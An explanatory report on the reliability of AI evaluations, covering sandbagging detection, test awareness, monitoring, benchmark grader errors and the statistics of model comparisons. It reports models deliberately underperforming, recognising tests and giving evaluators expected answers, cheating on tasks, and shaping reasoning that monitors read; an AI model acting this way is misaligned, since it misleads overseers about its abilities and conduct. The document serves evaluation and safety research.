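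In about 70% of samples from Apollo Research's test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), GPT-5.6 Sol was entirely wrong about what the test was for. This makes it less likely that Sol was skilfully giving the testers what they wanted, but good conduct from a model that has misunderstood a test is also weak evidence of how it would act if it understood. Apollo concluded in *Scheming research* that it had no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with.

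### Sandbagging and an attempt to detect it

Test awareness can also affect capability tests, because a model that recognises one may sandbag, or deliberately underperform. A model that hid its knowledge of biology could end up with weaker safeguards than it needs. In a different test, Apollo gave Sol a reason to answer questions wrongly, and Sol's accuracy did not drop. This is evidence against sandbagging under that particular incentive, but Sol might still sandbag under others.

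In a study led by AISI, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether one team could detect sandbagging in models prepared by another. The first team prepared five models. Two were password-locked, so they underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained the password. The other three performed at their full ability, but the team could give them harmless quirks, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The second team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests, without knowing how the models had been trained.

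In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and flagged all three honest ones, so three of their four alarms were false. Calling every model honest would have been right for three of the five.

In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train each model on up to 16 worked examples from a stronger model. They found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

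| Method | Success at finding sandbagging | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts and varying prompts | Missed a sandbagging model | Many, because harmless quirks looked suspicious |
| Looking for signs of deception in internal activity | Correctly flagged one sandbagging model | Some, also caused by quirks |
| Training on correct examples from the same test | Restored full ability in both sandbagging models | Some, because honest models sometimes improved too |

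Training worked best, and even one correct example was enough to restore the hidden ability. Training on examples from other tests, or training the models not to refuse, did not reliably remove or reveal the sandbagging. If a model's score rises from 40% to 60% after training on correct examples, we can't tell from the score alone whether the model stopped hiding what it could do or learned something about the task or how to answer it.

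The explanation matters less to a tester who only wants to know how capable a model is, because 60% is the better estimate either way. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this training to remove possible sandbagging, even when they can't tell whether a model was sandbagging. A tester who wants to know whether the model is deceptive needs more evidence.

The results don't give a general error rate, since they come from one team of testers and very few models. The researchers also trained the models directly to sandbag, so the models had no need to write out a plan that testers could read. A model that reasons openly about doing badly might be easier to catch. But as with the earlier password-locked models, sandbagging that arises in another way may be harder to undo.

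### Whether realism can keep pace

The case for better tests rests mainly on the replays. GPT-5.2 judged replays to be tests barely more often than it did real conversations, and the simulated tools fooled GPT-5.4 about half the time. So far, the realism of tests for common faults in ordinary conversations has kept up with models' ability to recognise them.

Stronger models may also be better at spotting simulations. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged pairs of real and simulated agent records, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 42% of the time, compared with 49.5% for GPT-5.4. Both the judge and the records had changed, so this doesn't prove that Sol is better at telling them apart. Still, developers have to recheck the realism of their simulations with each new model.

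A model could correctly infer that an extreme scene is probably a test, even if every detail were realistic, because such scenes are so rare in real use. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is a test, and a chance to cover up a major fraud comes up in one test in ten but only one real conversation in a million. That scene is then about 100 times as likely to come from a test as from real use. Mythos Preview did show clear signs of test awareness mainly in the most extreme scenarios.

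Those who want to rely more on observed use can point to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes letting a limited group of staff use a model trained for long tasks. This use revealed new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, combines both approaches. The company runs fixed tests, monitors models during training and internal use, replays real conversations, and has auditors search for misconduct. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) summarises OpenAI's warning that newer models can often recognise a test and may give the answers that evaluators expect. Inconsistent data or unrealistic tool responses can reveal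 that a scenario is a test.

Monitoring models in real use can also miss misconduct, because a monitor may need to read a model's reasoning to recognise it. AISI found that monitors with access to Sol's reasoning remained effective, while those that saw only its actions were much less reliable. Sol was also slightly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, at shaping its reasoning on request, succeeding in 1.3% of cases compared with 0.4% at a length of about 5,000 tokens. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, therefore argues for keeping models' reasoning readable, giving independent evaluators proper access and strengthening safeguards after release. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, examine how testing before release, monitoring models in use and investigating incidents may all become harder.

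Outsiders would also need more access than they have now. METR (2026) argues that pre-release tests cannot rule out that a better-behaved model has only learned to avoid detection, because checking this requires deep access to internal systems.

Real conversations are better suited to estimating how often common faults occur, and limited internal use of the model to looking for new ones. Neither can show that a model would behave well in a rare situation with very high stakes. Testing for such situations still requires invented scenes, because waiting for a real one would risk the harm that the test is meant to prevent.

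## Practices that reduce both errors, and what each costs

The table compares eight cases in which models outgrew a test or people misread its results. The last case is behaviour tests that models recognise as tests.

| Test | What was wrong | Resulting error | How people found it | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Wrong answer keys, then models that solved nearly everything | Strong models looked weaker than they were | AI and human reviewers checked the problems | Corrected keys, and new tests made of unsolved problems |
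| METR's time horizon | Too few long tasks | Readings for the best models could be far too high or too low | Wide margins of error and reanalysis | Longer tasks |
| Apple's puzzles | Impossible puzzles, and answers longer than the token limit | False negatives on the largest puzzles | Critics worked through the rules and counted tokens | Solvable puzzles with shorter answers |
| SWE-bench | Tests that required unstated details or checked too little | Both errors | Engineers and maintainers read tasks and patches | Graders written for the purpose |
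| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheating by the model | Either error, depending on the scoring rule | Reviewers read transcripts | Results under three scoring rules |
| Cyber ranges | Budgets that ran out, and networks without defenders | False negatives from small budgets, false positives about defended networks | Longer runs and separate tests of evasion | Larger budgets |
| Biology tests | Written tests that every new model passed, and a laboratory trial that was too small | Possible false alarms | Comparisons with experts and novices | Precautionary safeguards, though the question stays open |
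| Behaviour tests | Models that recognised the test | Mostly false negatives about misconduct | Researchers read models' reasoning and altered their internal activity | Replays of real conversations |

The work a repair takes depends on where the fault lies. SWE-bench's main fault is in its grader, which testers can correct and use to re-mark saved answers without running any model again. Repairing a fault in the task, such as an impossible puzzle, or in the setup, such as a token limit or an undefended network, requires new runs. Cheating and test awareness come from the model itself, so a remedy may not work on the next model. The added line that greatly reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating had barely affected its predecessor.

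Scores alone rarely revealed the fault in a test. FrontierMath's early plateau looked like the models' limit until reviewers checked the problems. In most of the other cases, someone had to read tasks, answers or transcripts to find the fault, so expert time is a large part of the cost of a trustworthy test.

### Stating the claim and choosing the tasks

Testers are less likely to stretch a narrow result into a false positive if they write down the claim they are testing and the result that would refute it. Almost any score is compatible with "this agent can fix bugs", but "maintainers would merge at least half of this agent's patches" is refuted if the whole margin of error lies below 50%. If the claim is too narrow, though, testers may miss what falls outside it, such as the new kinds of failure that OpenAI's staff found by using a model.

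A claim that a model has an ability should also hold when the questions are reworded. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, compared the scores of seven small open models on original and reworded versions of eight sets of questions. In 38 of the 56 comparisons, the original wording gave a systematically higher or lower score, by as much as 15 points. Using several wordings of each question removes this error, while adding more questions in the same style would not. The extra wordings require more runs, and a careless one can change the right answer.

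Piloting a test on current models shows whether its tasks are too easy or too hard, and keeping some harder tasks in reserve lets testers extend the test when models improve. But dropping every question that the pilot models answer correctly raises the share of remaining questions with wrong answer keys, as probably happened with Humanity's Last Exam. Experts should therefore check the questions that all models fail before keeping them, and the test should include some questions that current models can solve.

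### Running known answers through the grader

Graders need to be tested too. Task writers can do this by running the grader on four answers to each task: the reference solution, a correct solution that works differently, an empty or lazy answer, and an answer with one subtle mistake. The grader should accept the first two and reject the others. The second answer would have exposed the SWE-bench test that required a particular function name, and the lazy answer exposes tests that check too little.

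The number of known answers limits how precisely this check can measure error rates. If a grader accepts 20 out of 20 independent correct answers, its false reject rate could still be as high as 14%. With 60 out of 60, the upper bound falls to about 5%. Testers who measure both error rates can put them into the correction formula used for SWE-bench Pro. When testers find false rejects, they will be tempted to loosen the grader, so they need to run the known wrong answers through it again after every change.

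The same idea works for a whole behaviour test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method by Kaplan that compares two samples of answers from the same model. Any difference the test finds between them is a false positive. Kaplan's method also includes cases with a known difference, and missing one is a false negative.

Statistical methods can flag suspicious questions in an existing benchmark for experts to review. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab reports that up to 84% of the questions flagged this way had errors. At that rate, about one flagged question in six is sound, so deleting them all without review would throw away good questions.

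Wrong answer keys do more damage when a test also measures how well a model predicts its own success. A model that gives a correct answer with high confidence looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Researchers at Princeton University report in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that removing known grading errors from a customer service benchmark improved nearly every agent's score for predicting its own success.

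### Tuning the setup and fixing the rules

Testers try different prompts, tools and budgets to avoid false negatives. If they do this on the tasks they report, they will choose settings that happen to suit those tasks, and the score will be too high. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using a few tasks for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final score.

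That split makes the final score less precise on a small benchmark. Of 200 questions, only 40 to 60 would remain for scoring, and with 50, the standard error of a score of 80% would rise from 2.8 points to 5.7. The network adds that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of tuning tasks matters more. A tester with few tasks may do better to tune on an older benchmark of the same kind.

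Testers also need to set scoring rules before the final runs. These should cover refusals, crashes, cheating, exhausted budgets and answers in the wrong format. Rules set in advance can still have faults. If testers find one they didn't foresee, they can publish the results under both the original and corrected rules and explain the change.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose two models answer 200 questions and score 80% and 84%. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 2.8 points for the first model and 2.6 for the second. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is

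√(2.83² + 2.59²) = 3.8 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from −3.5 to 11.5 points. This range includes zero, so the four-point lead could easily be due to chance.

Models usually answer the same questions, however, and some questions are hard for both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends a paired comparison, which looks at the difference on each question. Only the questions on which one model succeeds and the other fails affect the gap. If there are *d* of these, the standard error is

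√(*d* − 8²/200) / 200

where 8 is the better model's lead in questions. If the models disagree on 32 questions, with 20 in favour of the better model and 12 against, the standard error is 2.8 points and the lead may still be chance. If they disagree on only 12, split ten to two, it falls to 1.7 points, and two equally good models would produce such a lopsided split only about 4% of the time.

The case with 32 disagreements is fairly typical. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score. Pairing takes almost no extra work, but outsiders can do it only if developers publish results for each question.

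Repeating each question can help even more. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant without pairing. Pairing reduces this to eight points, and pairing combined with averaging over many answers per question reduces it to between two and four. Repetition helps here because a paired comparison removes much of the error from the choice of questions, so most of the remaining error comes from randomness in the answers. In METR's data, another run of the same task adds little, because METR wants to know how a model would do on long tasks in general, and the choice of tasks affects that estimate most.

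**Clustered questions.** Ten questions about one passage are worth fewer than ten about separate passages, because a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. If every group has *m* questions and the correlation within a group is *ρ*, the standard error grows by a factor of about

√(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

On DROP, a reading benchmark with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the correlation between answers about the same passage tripled the standard error, from 0.44 points to 1.34.

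In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested one small mathematics model on school problems made by changing the details in templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. With ten templates, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only about half the time. Using few sources reduces precision less on SWE-bench Verified, where tasks from the same project have less in common, but 40 tasks from two projects still give only as much precision as about 26 chosen at random. Qiu could predict this loss for a typical new system from the public results of ten earlier ones, so testers can plan for it before paying for any runs.

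**Statistical power.** Power is the chance that a test detects a difference that really exists. If the true gap is four points and the paired standard error is 2.8, the 200-question test detects it only about 29% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time while keeping false positives at 5%, the number of questions must be

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.16 / 0.04² = 784

Here 1.96 comes from the false positive rate, 0.84 comes from the power, 0.16 is the variance of the difference on one question, and 0.04 is the gap. Reducing the false positive rate to 1% would raise the requirement to about 1,170 questions. In Miller's example, which has less noise but a smaller gap of three points, a test needs 969 questions. Miller suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000.

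Many of the tests in the eight cases are small, which makes the usual formula for the margin of error unreliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found in simulations that with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and that smaller tests did worse. When a model passes everything, the formula gives a margin of zero. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy cyber range in all 12 runs, but the Wilson interval, one of the methods the paper recommends, puts its true success rate between 76% and 100%.

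Comparing many models also creates false positives. Ten models make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about two false differences on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a method for analysing all the models together. The software library *evalci* (2026) offers corrections such as Holm's method, which requires the clearest of the 45 differences to be significant at the 0.11% level instead of 5%. The stricter threshold misses more real differences, so testers who care about one comparison should name it in advance.

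### Reading the runs and reporting the result

A surprising pass may be a cheat, and a surprising failure may be a fault in the grader or setup. Reviewers can catch both by reading transcripts, but they should read passes as well as failures, including a random sample of ordinary passes. Suppose a grader wrongly fails ten of 200 answers and wrongly passes ten others, so that the errors cancel and the overall score is correct. A developer who checks only the failures will fix the first ten errors and leave the model's score five percentage points too high.

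AI can do the first reading of transcripts. In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes giving each transcript to three AI reviewers, along with the intended solution and examples of what does and does not count as cheating. Each reviewer rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and NIST counts cases that average at least 5. A lower cut-off would catch more cheating but also flag more honest runs.

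When a result depends on an assumption, testers can report it under each reasonable alternative, as METR did with its three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. This prevents false confidence in one number, but it lets readers pick the number they like. It works best when testers state which result they would rely on for which decision.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on all questions of that kind, and the choice between them affects nearly every benchmark. The second has a wider margin of error because the benchmark includes only some of those questions. A clear difference between two models on the benchmark may therefore not be good evidence that they differ on similar questions. NIST also fitted a statistical model to the results of 22 language models, which narrowed the margins but required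 more assumptions about the data.

### When to retire a test

A natural time to stop using a benchmark to compare models is when the best model fails five questions or fewer. After that, a single run cannot show that a new model is better, even if the new model passes every question and however large the benchmark is. Suppose the best model fails five questions and a new one fails none. If the two were equally good, all five disagreements would favour the same model with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, which misses the usual 5% standard. Failures on broken questions should not count towards the five, because no new model ought to pass those.

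On the 41 private problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, that point comes at 36 correct answers, or 88%. Claude Fable 5 had reached that score by June 2026, about three months before GPT-6 Astra reached 98%. A replacement test needs to be ready well before then, since writing one can take many months.

A test used to rule out a dangerous ability can no longer do so once every new model passes it, as with the Virology Capabilities Test. Evidence that models have memorised the answers is a reason to retire any test, whatever the models score.

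Retiring a test once results meet a stated criterion prevents false negatives about new models, but cheating or memorised answers can make models meet it too early. Testers should read a sample of the passing attempts before retiring the test. They should also run several models on both the old test and its replacement, or they won't be able to compare past and future scores.

### What official guidance asks for

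Most official guidance on these practices is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), it recommends that testers document what they want to measure, report margins of error, guard against cheating and avoid claims that go beyond the benchmark. In August, NIST published another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), on designing tests for particular applications.

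The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and treat reliability as a separate goal. In a study of 14 models, they ran each task five times and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Two agents that each succeed 70% of the time may be very different to work with if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably.

The International Network also recommends checking AI graders against human judgments and calculating statistical power. But its guidance does not cover tests of agents, tests of behaviour or trials with human participants, which make up most of the eight cases. It refers testers to other documents for some of these.

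Appendix 3 of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network notes. This means that a result must not come from a flaw in the test, it must hold in real conditions, and others must be able to reproduce it. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and following the code is one way to show that they have done so.

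It is hard to judge how far developers follow any of this, because the best figures describe general practice, not compliance with the NIST draft or the EU code. Only 16% of the academic benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. At 50%, the true margin of error is twice as wide as the published one.

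### Three trade-offs

**Secrecy and outside checking.** Keeping questions private limits memorisation, but it also stops outsiders from checking them for mistakes. Outsiders could audit DeepSWE within days because it is public, while many of FrontierMath's faults remained for about a year and a half. NIST has chosen secrecy for a new programme that tests models on unseen data, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

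A benchmark's makers can let outsiders check for broken tasks while keeping most tasks private by publishing a random sample and no longer scoring models on it. If 10% of the tasks are broken, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one broken task. The sample has to be random because makers who choose the tasks themselves will probably publish their best. They can give a few outside auditors access to the remaining tasks under a confidentiality agreement.

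**Realism and control.** Tasks from real projects resemble the work people care about, but they come with unclear instructions and tests written for another purpose. Controlling test conditions more tightly makes a result easier to interpret but may make it less relevant, as with AISI's limits on internet access in its cyber tests.

**Time per task and number of tasks.** Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each FrontierCode task. At that rate, the 1,000 tasks Miller suggests would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work for one person. Benchmarks that take this long to build will therefore stay small, and their makers have to divide the budget between new tasks and repeated runs.

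Let *D* be the variance in a model's success rate between tasks and *R* the variance between its runs of the same task. If a new task costs *t* and a run costs *r*, the most precise score for a given budget comes from about

√(*Rt* / *Dr*)

runs per task. Suppose a task costs 100 times as much as a run. If *R* is twice *D*, as in one of Miller's examples, testers should run each task about 14 times. If *R* is a tenth of *D*, which is closer to METR's tasks, three runs are enough and the rest of the money should go into new tasks.

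Wang points out that a hard task graded only as pass or fail gives very little information for the work involved. Partial credit, as used on AISI's cyber ranges, gives more. But designing and checking the intermediate marks takes more expert time, and the grader can get each one wrong.
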